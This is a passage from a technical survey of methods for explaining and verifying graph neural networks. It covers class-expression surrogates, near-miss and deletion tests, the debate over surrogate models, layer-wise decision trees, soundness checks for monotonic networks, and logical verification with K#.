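Köhler and Heindorf used class expressions to look for spurious correlations. Their artificial data set, Hetero-BA-Shapes, consists of a random background graph of 10,000 nodes, built by attaching each new node to three others, and 1,000 five-node "houses", each joined to the background by a single edge. A house has one node of type A at the top, two of type B in the middle and two of type C at the bottom. Background nodes have type A, B or C with a probability of 20% each and type D with 40%. A node of type B has label 1 if it belongs to a house and label 0 otherwise, so about half of the B nodes have label 1. The teacher, a two-layer GraphSAGE network, reached an accuracy of 0.97 on a separate test graph.

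The student's language is EL, with a single role, "to". A beam search starts with 10,000 random expressions such as "B and (to some A)". In each of ten rounds, it copies every expression, adds one more "to some" clause at a random place in each copy, and keeps the best 10,000 of the 20,000 candidates.

Köhler and Heindorf compared two ways of scoring candidate expressions. The first is fidelity on a separate graph of 15,000 nodes. The second uses generated graphs instead of the data. For each expression, a program generates 100 graphs that satisfy it, creating a node for each class name and an edge for each role. Whenever it needs a neighbour, it chooses at random whether to try to reuse an existing node. The expression's score is the mean or maximum of the network's outputs for label 1 on these graphs, minus 0.5 for every class name in the expression.

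The table lists the three best expressions from each search, with three correct descriptions of the house for comparison. "Match" is the number of house nodes that the expression names, divided by that number plus the house nodes it misses and the extra nodes it adds:

| Expressions | Fidelity | Match with the house | Highest network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best by network score | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.45, 0.63, 0.63 | 12.52, 12.39, 11.89 |
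| Best by fidelity | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.40, 0.40, 2.67 |
| Correct descriptions, from short to long | 0.93, 0.96, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −1.91, 1.67, 2.35 |

Apart from the order of its clauses, the expression with the highest fidelity is

B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.C ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B))

The match with the house shows only that such expressions describe the rule behind the labels, though Köhler and Heindorf conclude from it that they explain the network correctly. An expression that reproduced the true labels perfectly would agree with the network wherever the network is right, so its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy, and here both are 0.97. The expression also nests three roles, while a two-layer network can follow only two, so the expression and the network must differ on some graphs.

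The low scores in the second row do not refute these expressions either. A score measures how strongly the network favours label 1, and an ordinary member of a class need not get an extreme score. Comparing these scores with those of real house nodes would help, but Köhler and Heindorf do not report the latter.

The expressions in the first row have the opposite problem. The network scores their graphs highly, but their fidelity is only 0.50, no better than giving every node the same label. We therefore learn almost nothing from them about which nodes the network usually labels 1. The 0.50 must refer to B nodes only. Each expression requires type B, so its fidelity over all 15,000 nodes could hardly fall below 73%.

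To find out what produced the highest score, Köhler and Heindorf removed one type of edge at a time from the top-scoring graph:

| Edges removed | Part of the house? | Network score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.52 |
| B–D | No | 5.87 |
| A–B | Yes | 7.75 |
| B–B | Yes | 8.08 |
| B–C | Yes | 9.91 |
| A–D | No | 10.97 |
| A–C | No | 11.67 |
| D–D | No | 12.12 |
| C–D | No | 12.28 |
| A–A | No | 12.52 |
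| C–C | Yes | 12.52 |

Köhler and Heindorf expected the score to fall when they removed the house's edges and to rise when they removed other edges. It fell for three of the four edge types in the house, so the network responds to parts of the house. The score didn't change for C–C edges, probably because the graph had none, in which case the test provides no information about them. Removing B–D edges caused the largest drop, although houses contain no D nodes. Köhler and Heindorf take this as a sign that the network learned spurious correlations.

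The way the data was built suggests a different interpretation. Nearly every B node in the background has at least three neighbours, so at least 78% of them have a D neighbour. A house has only one edge to the background, so at most about 20% of the B nodes in houses have a D neighbour. In the training data, a D neighbour alone is therefore evidence against label 1, and a network that had learned only this correlation would lower its score. The high score more likely comes from a combination of neighbours that was rare or absent in training.

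This reading fits Köhler and Heindorf's argument that maximising fidelity describes a network's general behaviour, because it takes every node into account, while maximising the network's score finds outliers. Outliers are useful for debugging. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) also searches for graphs with high scores, and some of the graphs it found only partly matched the true patterns. The researchers suspected that the network was using incomplete features, so they tested it on graphs built with misleading patterns. The network misclassified many of them.

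### Querying the network on chosen graphs

These experiments suggest a routine for testing an expression:

1. Collect rival expressions with about the same fidelity.
2. Run the network on graphs where the rivals give different labels.
3. Take graphs that satisfy the leading expression and build near-misses, each of which breaks a single condition.
4. Delete the named part from graphs that have it, and add it to graphs that lack it.
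5. Retrain the network, learn a new expression, and compare it with the old one.

Some rival expressions are in the learner's list of best expressions. Forbidding the learner to use a certain name can produce others. If fidelity hardly changes without "Nitrogen_dioxide", the existing data cannot show whether the network uses this group, and finding out requires new queries to the network.

Two expressions fitted all ten of the example molecules in earlier sections: "nitrogen dioxide or phenanthrene" and "nitrogen but no methyl". Four simple compounds, each a benzene ring with one or two groups attached, are enough to compare them:

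| Compound | Nitrogen dioxide | Methyl | "Nitrogen dioxide or phenanthrene" | "Nitrogen but no methyl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nitrotoluene | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aniline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Toluidine | No | Yes | No | No |

If the network labels nitrobenzene and nitrotoluene mutagenic and the other two not, the first expression matches its behavior. If it labels only nitrobenzene and aniline mutagenic, the second does. If it labels only nitrobenzene mutagenic, both expressions are wrong, and the network may require both nitrogen dioxide and the absence of methyl. A real test would use many such sets of four, because these compounds could be exceptions to how the network usually classifies.

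Near-misses test the conditions within one expression. For the fraud expression, a user can change the asset account's type, remove one of its two go-betweens, or redirect a go-between's payment from the criminal to an innocent account. If one of these changes never affects the network's output, the network probably does not use that condition. The result for each condition is a flip rate. Let x be a graph that satisfies the expression and x′ its near-miss:

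flip rate = (pairs where T(x) is "yes" and T(x′) is "no") / (pairs where T(x) is "yes")

The flip rate needs a control, which is the flip rate for edits of equal size that leave the expression true. If breaking the condition flips 90% of the labels and random control edits flip 85%, the network is fragile, and the test provides little support for the expression.

A deletion test can miss a part that the network uses. If a molecule has two nitrogen dioxide groups and the user deletes only one, the expression still holds and the label should stay the same. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) addresses this by combining two measures. Sufficiency is high if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessity is high if changes to the named part alter the prediction. The degree of faithfulness is their harmonic mean, which is zero if either measure is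 zero. For example, a network may accept any graph with a red node. In a graph with three red nodes, one is sufficient for the prediction, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction, so its necessity is zero. The paper proves that the smallest subgraph sufficient for a class can have zero faithfulness.

A class expression avoids part of this problem because it can cover all three red nodes with a single "some", but the user still has to delete every occurrence. Expressions with "or" need even more care, because a molecule may satisfy both alternatives.

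Edits also tend to change several things at once. Deleting a nitrogen dioxide group removes a nitrogen and two oxygens and makes the molecule smaller, so if the prediction flips, "hasAtom some Nitrogen" could explain it just as well. Replacing the group with an amino group, which turns nitrobenzene into aniline, keeps the nitrogen, so its loss could not explain a flip. After every edit, the program has to write the new graph into the ontology and repeat the instance check, since changing one bond can remove a ring or create a different group.

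### Edited graphs unlike any real one

A more serious weakness of all tests with artificial or edited graphs is that the network's output may be arbitrary if a graph looks like nothing in the training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) raised this objection to faithfulness scores computed by removing edges. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) reports that evaluations of graph explanations often still neglect the problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that a poor score may be due to the network's weak generalisation to altered graphs, not to a bad explanation.

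McCloskey and colleagues warn that deleting an atom can leave a molecule that violates the rules of valency, and that the network may respond to this artefact. In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), removing a single well-chosen edge was enough to change every "mutagenic" prediction to "non-mutagenic". The paper treats this as a reason to use domain knowledge, because some edits change the prediction merely by damaging the molecule. A deletion test on such a network could appear to confirm almost any expression that mentions the affected bond.

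The safest remedy is to look first for real pairs of molecules that differ in one group, such as nitrobenzene and aniline. A large database contains many such pairs. Where real pairs are missing, replacing a part is better than cutting it out, and editing a real graph is better than building a small one from the expression alone. Köhler and Heindorf's generated graphs contain only the nodes that an expression names, whereas the network had learned from nodes in a graph of 15,000. The later paper *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2026) generates more realistic graphs, with several node types and realistic node features. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce examples that resemble its training data.

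A deletion test is meaningful only if the part in the explanation occurs in a real graph, so it also helps to check for this. The impossible structures in GraphTrail's drawings for BBBP do not occur in any real graph, and Geng and colleagues found the same problem on Mutagenicity.

Unrealistic graphs are still useful because they show what the network computes for such inputs. One that the network misclassifies is a practical problem when an attacker can choose the input, as a fraudster can choose payments. But the same graph is weak evidence of why the network labelled last year's accounts as it did.

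### Retraining the network

Retraining from a new random start shows whether an expression is specific to one trained network. If the new network is equally accurate but its best expression names different parts, neither expression should count as "the" reason for the label. If the same expression recurs, the networks may share a reason, or the data and the learner's biases may produce it whatever the network does. The second explanation seems likely for the AIFB data in the EDGE study, where CELOE's scores against the true labels were identical for two different networks. Near-miss queries on each new network can help decide between the two explanations.

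A stronger version of the test changes the data to distinguish between competing explanations. If nitrogen dioxide and chlorine always occur together, a chemist can add molecules that have only one of them. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, tried something similar with models that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. They added inactive molecules with the same fragments as the active ones, and the attribution method then missed fewer of the fragments that determined the labels. However, training on new data produces a new network. Even if the retrained network relies on nitrogen dioxide, the original may have relied on chlorine.

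McCloskey and colleagues use retraining to test whether a network can learn a given rule from a data set. The user labels the graphs by the rule, trains a network on these labels, and checks what it has learned. For a protein called ADRB2, their rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain that ends in a charged nitrogen. The network classified the held-out molecules perfectly, but the attribution method consistently highlighted only the nitrogen. A small edit that broke the rule lowered the score only from 0.999 to 0.995. The nitrogen was apparently such a good shortcut in this data set that the network did not need to learn the rest of the rule. If a class expression fails this test, a network trained on the original labels may well have taken a similar shortcut.

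Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use retraining to test how well explainers find the causes of the label, rather than whether the original network relies on what they mark. They train new networks to focus on the parts that an explainer marked, then test these networks on graphs that differ from the training graphs, for example in molecular weight. The explainer's score is the percentage by which the guided network outperforms an unguided one. After training 11,200 models, they recommend this score for ranking explainers. But if the original network used a shortcut, an explanation that faithfully marked the shortcut would score badly, because the guided network would do badly on the new graphs. An explanation that marked the real causes could score well even though the original network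 didn't use them.

### The dispute over surrogate models

A student that imitates a network is a surrogate model, and researchers have argued for years about whether surrogates should count as explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that they can mislead people who know the subject. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then three explanations of it with fidelities between 97% and 99%. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and gave each student either the model itself or one of the explanations:

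| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender? | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal history | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with criminal history only | No | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal history" means earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences were very large, even though the instructions stated that the explanations were correlational. Six other students could explore different explanations interactively, such as by asking how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Anyone who controls the ontology could mislead users in the same way by leaving out a sensitive class name and letting the learner find a correlated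 substitute.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates in general. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. If it always agreed, nobody would need the original model. Even a near-perfect surrogate may use different features from the model, as Rudin illustrates with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in this model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. The surrogates in the bail study left out a feature that the model used, whereas ProPublica's may have included one that COMPAS did not use. Rudin proposes calling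 surrogates "summaries of predictions" and using interpretable models for important decisions.

A bounded graph neural network always has an exactly equivalent ALCQ expression, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for these networks. But the expression may be too long to read. If it is short, Rudin's advice to use it in place of the network makes sense.

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements either. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates to scientific idealisations, which provide understanding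 as long as users know where these depart from the truth.

Both replies seem right about what a surrogate can offer, but a fidelity score alone doesn't establish either benefit. An expression that names a correlated feature gives wrong predictions when someone changes that feature, and the score measures how often the surrogate disagrees with the network, but not on which graphs. Testing near-misses and deletions can provide some of this missing information. Without those tests, Rudin's more modest term suits a class expression better than "explanation".

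Even a class expression that passes every test describes only the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a network but missed what made it more accurate. They predicted the true values less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes without relying on what causes them. If a network relies on phenanthrene, a chemist has a hypothesis about mutagenicity that still needs support from chemical theory or laboratory experiments.

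Self-explainable graph neural networks, which output a subgraph with each prediction as its explanation, still need testing. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that many of these networks can be as accurate as possible while their subgraphs have nothing to do with how they infer the labels. Such explanations can arise naturally in training, or an attacker can plant them to hide the use of sensitive attributes. Most existing faithfulness measures can fail to detect them, so Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a new measure, which marked both kinds as unfaithful.

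## Extracting and proving rules from the network's own layers

Near-miss and deletion tests can refute a class expression, but they cannot prove that the network follows it, because nobody can run the network on every possible graph. DL-Learner does not use the network's weights or the vectors that each layer computes, although both are available to anyone who has the trained network. Some methods use the vectors to guide the student, and others use the weights to prove that a rule holds on every graph.

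### One decision tree per layer

Pluska and colleagues fit a sequence of decision trees, one for each layer of the network and one for the final label. They call the result an iterated decision tree and build it as follows:

1. A program makes a table with one row for every node in the training graphs. The columns record which features the node has and how many of its neighbours have each feature.
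2. From this table, an ordinary tree learner predicts the vector that the network gives each node after its first layer. Each test in the tree asks whether a count exceeds some number.
3. The program groups leaves with similar predicted vectors. Each group becomes a new yes-or-no feature of the nodes.
4. The program adds the new features to the table and repeats the process for the next layer.
5. For graph classification, the last tree counts over all the nodes of a graph and predicts the network's label.

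Each tree except the last has at most four leaves. Four leaves can form 16 different groups, so the program repeatedly merges the closest pair and keeps only the seven groups that arise along the way.

Suppose that the first tree asks whether a node has a red neighbour and, if so, whether it has more than one. Its leaves then hold the nodes with no red neighbour, with exactly one, and with at least two. If the network gives similar vectors to nodes with none and nodes with several, these two leaves form the group "not exactly one red neighbour". A second tree that asks for at least two neighbours in this group produces the expression

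edge min 2 (not (edge exactly 1 Red))

This is an ALCQ expression, because "exactly 1" means "min 1 and not min 2". Each layer of the network added one level of nesting. The trees can also test proportions, such as "more than half of the neighbours".

The table gives the results for a graph convolutional network as the teacher. The last column refers to a student with the same design that learned every tree from the true labels and never used the network:

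| Data set | Network's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's fidelity | Fidelity without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BZR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| PROTEINS | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Artificial rule 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial rule 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Artificial rule 3 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

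On AIDS, a set of 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they are active against HIV, the student is the rule about 12 nodes mentioned earlier. Its first tree has no splits, so every atom falls in the same leaf, and the last tree counts the atoms in that leaf. The student is wrong on 1% of the molecules and the network on 8%, so the student can repeat at most an eighth of the network's mistakes. The rule therefore describes a pattern in the data set and is not evidence that the network counts atoms.

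Pluska and colleagues would not count that as a failure, because they want a readable classifier for the data and use the network only as guidance. But a classifier that outperforms the network must disagree with it on some inputs, and so explains it less well. As suggested for the EDGE results, the classifier may have done better because the network reproduced the true labels of its training graphs.

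The last column is the baseline needed for the EDGE results. Access to the network raises fidelity by seven percentage points on the second artificial rule and by four on PROTEINS, but by at most two on the other data sets. On BZR and PROTEINS, two networks of different designs agree 90% of the time, more often than either student agrees with the first network.

On BAMultiShapes, one student classified every test graph correctly. It classifies a graph as having exactly two of the three shapes if more than 31.2% of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and more than 14 nodes have at most one. The rule does not mention houses, wheels or grids, which its logic generally cannot describe. For BZR and PROTEINS, the students often consist of more than ten trees, and Pluska and colleagues leave interpreting them to future work.

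### Soundness and completeness

The rule C ⊑ A means that every node that satisfies C gets the label A. The rule is sound for a network if it holds for the network's output on every input graph. It is complete if every node that the network labels A satisfies C. A rule or set of rules with both properties is equivalent to the network.

Measured against the network's labels, a sound rule has 100% precision on every test set, and a complete rule has 100% recall. High output fidelity does not imply that a rule is sound or complete, because fidelity is an average over one sample. A sound rule can also have low fidelity. For example, the class Nothing gives a sound rule for any network because it has no instances.

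A one-layer network for bank accounts makes the difference concrete. For an account that pays c criminals and b businesses, it computes

σ(2c − b − 1)

where σ again cuts numbers off at 0 and 1, and it flags the account if the result is 1. On data in which no account pays both kinds, "pays some Criminal" agrees with this network every time. Yet the rule is unsound. An account that pays one criminal gets σ(1) = 1, but if it also pays one business it gets σ(0) = 0.

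Sound rules for this network do exist:

- (pays min 1 Criminal) and (pays max 0 Business)
- (pays min 2 Criminal) and (pays max 2 Business)
- (pays min 3 Criminal) and (pays max 4 Business)

The series of rules is infinite, and no finite part of it is complete. For example, the network flags an account that pays four criminals and six businesses, but the first three rules all miss it.

### Checking rules when no weight is negative

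The rule "pays some Criminal" fails because businesses have a negative weight. A monotonic network has no negative weights and here takes sums or maxima, so adding to a graph cannot turn a "yes" into a "no". Checking the rule for such a network only requires running it on the smallest graph that satisfies the rule, an account with a single payment to a criminal. If the network flags this account, it flags every account that pays a criminal, because the surroundings of each one contain this small graph.

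Some rules must be tested on more than one graph, because two variables can stand for the same individual. For example, a network may flag accounts that pay at least two others. The rule "x pays y and x pays z" passes the test when y and z are different accounts but fails when they are the same one, so it is unsound unless it also requires y and z to differ.

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) applies this check to link prediction, the task of finding missing facts in a knowledge graph. The network computes a vector for every node, and a scoring function turns two nodes' vectors into a score for each possible relation between them. The system predicts a fact if its score reaches a threshold. In the scoring function RESCAL, the score for relation R between nodes with vectors h and t is hᵀM_R t, where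 M_R is a matrix of learned weights. Making M_R non-negative keeps the whole system monotonic. No such restriction works for functions based on distance, such as TransE, because they subtract one vector from the other.

During training, Morris and colleagues set every negative weight to zero after each step. The table shows the averages over five runs for RESCAL with maximum aggregation. The first three data sets contain facts that known rules generated, and the others are standard benchmarks:

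| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Sound rules with one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 of 605 |
| WN-sym | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 of 605 |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 of 605 |
| fb237v1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 of 162,000 |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 of 405 |
| nellv1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 of 980 |

On the first three data sets, the restriction lowers performance by two to five percentage points, but it makes it possible to check whether the network learned the rules behind the data. On WN-sym, 92% of these rules were sound, compared with 60% on WN-hier and 40% on WN-cup_nmhier, where some of the rules involve negation.

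The large gain on fb237v1 needs caution because a badly placed threshold may explain much of the ordinary network's low accuracy. That network had a recall of 97% but a precision of only 55%, so it accepted most of the false candidates too. Yet on the validation data it ranked true facts above false ones far better than the restricted network did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.96 compared with 0.61.

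With a different scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 one-condition rules on nellv1 were sound. So many sound rules are a sign that the network predicts too many facts. Its recall was 100%, but its precision was 52%. If a network predicts every fact, every rule is sound for it. A rule can also be sound because of the architecture. The scoring function DistMult gives the same score in both directions, so if a rule for "x is a parent of y" is sound, the rule that concludes "y is a parent of x" from the same conditions is also sound.

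Morris and colleagues prove that any of these networks with maximum aggregation is equivalent to a finite set of sound rules. The same holds for those with sums if the scoring function has RESCAL's general form. The set consists of all sound rules up to a certain size, which is very large. With ten relations, two layers and vectors of length 50, a single rule in the maximum case may mention 1,000 neighbours of one node. In practice, a user searches for short sound rules and does not know which predictions they leave unexplained.

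### Mean aggregation

A network whose layers take the mean over neighbours can fail to be monotonic even if its weights are non-negative, because adding a neighbour can lower the mean. Morris and Horrocks study such networks and show that some of them have no equivalent in first-order logic. One such network accepts a node if at least half of its neighbours have a certain label.

They then ask which rules built from "and", "or", "some" and "at least n" can be sound, and the answer is discouraging. Suppose the rule "Asset and (pays min 2 Criminal) ⊑ Fraud" is sound. If an account satisfies it and we add payments to more and more unlabelled accounts, the condition still holds, so the network must still output "fraud". But the mean over the payees approaches the value for an unlabelled account, and the two criminals contribute almost nothing. The network must therefore flag every asset account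 that makes any payment.

In general, any sound rule of this kind follows from simpler sound rules that test only the node's own labels and whether it has at least one neighbour of each edge type. One run of the network on a tiny graph decides whether such a simple rule is sound. Morris and Horrocks trained mean-aggregation networks on seven data sets and counted these rules, leaving out any that followed from a shorter one. All figures are averages over five runs:

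| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Sound rules | Rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

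The restriction lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on WN-hier_nmhier, whose facts partly depend on negation, and by six on LUBM, a data set about universities. Accuracy rises on the other five data sets.

In WN-sym, rules of the form "if R holds from x to y, it also holds from y to x" generated the added facts, and the network is right on every test case. A student made of these rules would presumably have almost perfect fidelity, yet the rules are not sound for the network, because its predictions violate them on some graph outside the test data. By contrast, earlier work found all the rules behind WN-sym to be sound for networks that take sums with non-negative weights.

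One sound rule on LUBM, "Thing ⊑ Publication", has no conditions, so the network labels every individual a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace this to the fact that publications in LUBM have no incoming edges. Another sound rule shows that the network labels anyone who advises a student an associate professor. Neither fault was apparent from the accuracy of 91.5%. Other rules are odd but harmless, such as one about individuals that are both a department and an undergraduate student. Such rules can be sound because soundness covers every possible graph, including those that never occur.

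For a single prediction, Morris and Horrocks construct a sound rule that describes the node's whole neighbourhood and fixes the number of neighbours, so that extra neighbours cannot dilute the mean. On LUBM, these rules have 25 conditions on average. A short rule could replace the long one for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, though some of the short rules are as absurd as the one about publications.

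### Translating the network into a formula

The methods above require a network trained in a special way. Another approach leaves negative weights alone and translates the network into logic. Nunn and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks*, introduced K# for this purpose. It is the logic mentioned earlier that can compare two counts, and #Criminal in its formulas stands for the number of a node's successors that are criminals. The network for bank accounts becomes

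2 · #Criminal − #Business − 1 ≥ 1

For a network with several layers, the translation starts at the input and works upwards. If the weights are whole numbers and every layer ends with σ, each entry of each vector is either 0 or 1, so a formula can define when the entry is 1. The formulas for the next layer count the successors that satisfy the earlier formulas. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* proves that the translation takes polynomial time, provided that the program stores each formula once and refers back to it.

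Four questions about a network and an expression then become problems for a reasoner:

| Question | What the reasoner does |
|---|---|
| Is the expression sound? | Searches for a graph where the expression holds and the network's formula fails |
| Is it complete? | Searches for a graph where the network's formula holds and the expression fails |
| Is it equivalent to the network? | Searches for a graph of either kind |
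| Can the network accept any graph that satisfies it? | Searches for a graph where both hold |

If the search for a counterexample comes up empty, the property holds on every graph. To test "pays some Criminal" for soundness, let p be the number of payees that are only criminals, q the number that are only businesses, and m the number that are both. A counterexample needs whole numbers with

p + m ≥ 1 and 2(p + m) − (q + m) − 1 ≤ 0

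One solution is m = 1 with p and q both 0, which describes an account whose only payee is both a criminal and a business. If the ontology rules out such payees, the user can add the condition m = 0. This leaves p = 1 and q = 1, the counterexample we found by hand. For the expression "(pays min 1 Criminal) and (pays max 0 Business)", q and m are both 0, and the conditions become p ≥ 1 and 2p ≤ 1. No number satisfies both, which proves the expression is sound.

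Splitting the successors into types in this way is the core of Nunn and Schwarzentruber's algorithm. The number of types doubles with each condition, so the calculation grows quickly. The later paper proves that the four problems are PSPACE-complete. They can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the expression, but every known method can take exponential time.

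K# covers networks that aggregate by summing, have whole-number weights, use σ as the activation function and have no readout. Most trained networks use ReLU, which has no upper limit. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), ReLU does not yet have a clear counterpart in modal logic, the family K# belongs to. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether it accepts at least one graph, even if each layer takes information only from a node's neighbours.

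A real computer avoids this obstacle because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* that with such numbers the problem is again PSPACE-complete, for ReLU and any other reasonable activation function. Their method, which they have implemented in a prototype, builds a counterexample step by step, adding nodes as needed. A user can also limit how many neighbours each node has, which suits chemistry because a carbon atom has at most four.

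Graph classification needs a readout, which makes checking soundness or completeness much harder. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, show that the check becomes coNEXPTIME-complete, meaning it can take exponential time even with a correct guess at each step. They also study a search limited to counterexamples with a fixed number of nodes, which is NP-complete, and have a prototype for it. If this search finds no counterexample, it proves soundness only for graphs up to that size. That is enough for a network that will only receive molecules within that limit. Storing numbers in fewer bits had little effect on their networks' accuracy, with 8-bit versions generally staying within one percentage point of the original.

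A translated formula is about as large as the network and no easier to read, so it cannot serve as the explanation, but it can be used to check one. DL-Learner can propose a short expression, which a reasoner can then prove or refute. The expression must be written in the network's own terms, so "Has some nitrogen dioxide" would have to become something like "Nitrogen and (bond min 2 Oxygen)". Names of rings have no exact translation.

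Many good explanations would also fail the check, because one strange graph can refute an expression. McCloskey and colleagues overturned a prediction by adding just one carbon atom. K# allows one-way edges, so a counterexample for a chemical network might contain a bond from carbon to oxygen but none back. Conditions that rule out unrealistic graphs make the result more meaningful, but the user has to write them.

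### Minimal sufficient sets in a linear network

Removing the non-linear functions makes guarantees for single nodes easy to compute. In simple graph convolution, the network averages the features over the neighbourhood a fixed number of times and then applies one linear classifier. Each class's score is therefore a weighted sum over node-feature pairs, such as "the word 'neural' occurs in a paper that this paper cites". Cavalcante and Rocha use this sum to compute their minimal sufficient sets of pairs, which logicians call abductive explanations.

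Suppose there are two classes, and the pairs present around a node contribute +5, +4, +1, −2 and −1 to the predicted class's lead over the other. The program removes pairs from the set one at a time, assuming the worst case, in which the helpful pairs outside the set are absent and the harmful ones are present. Without the +5, the worst-case lead is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the program can drop this pair. It must then keep the +4, because 1 − 3 is negative, and it can drop the rest. The +4 pair alone is sufficient. If the program had tried to remove the +4 first, it would have kept the +5 instead. A minimal set is therefore one of several possible reasons, and which one the user receives depends on the order of removal.

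The guarantee covers removing features, but not adding new words or changing any edges. The sets can also be large. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers, the median set has 32 pairs and the largest has 2,426. On PubMed, the median is 292 pairs.

Before they train the decision tree that supplies the global rules, Cavalcante and Rocha replace the identity of each neighbour with its distance. A typical condition in a rule is then "some node two steps away contributes feature j to the minimal set". They compare the result with LogicXGNN:

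| Data set | Fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN's fidelity | LogicXGNN's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

These fidelities are hard to interpret because the conditions depend on the prediction that the rules are supposed to reproduce. Applying a rule to a new paper requires running the network, taking its predicted class, and computing the minimal set for that class. With two classes, a word can enter the minimal set only if it favours the predicted class, so a single condition would reveal that class. With PubMed's three classes, the conditions reveal less about the prediction, but still something. A fair test would compute the conditions without using the predicted class.

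Cavalcante and Rocha state that the global rules, unlike the sets for single nodes, have no guarantee of sufficiency. They plan to cover other architectures by training a simple graph convolution to imitate them, but the guarantee would apply only to the imitation.

The table compares these methods with learning from predictions alone:

| Method | Access needed | Architectures | Guarantee | Readability |
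|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class expression learning | Predictions | Any | None | Short expressions in the ontology's terms |
| Iterated decision trees | Vectors from every layer | Message-passing networks | None | From one line to more than ten trees |
| Rule checks, sum or maximum | Training with non-negative weights, then outputs on small graphs | Monotonic networks | Each rule is sound; a complete set exists but is huge | Short rules, often thousands |
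| Rule checks, mean | Training with non-negative weights, then outputs on small graphs | Mean aggregation | Each rule is sound; a complete set may not exist | Very short rules, or about 25 conditions for one prediction |
| K# and its extensions | All weights | K#: sums, whole-number weights, σ; extensions: fixed-width numbers, other activations, readout | Proof or counterexample for a given expression | Depends on the expression; the network's own formula is unreadable |
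| Minimal sets with a decision tree | All weights and the graph | Simple graph convolution | Each set is sufficient if other features disappear; none for the global rules | 31 to 77 rules on the citation data; sets with dozens or hundreds of pairs |
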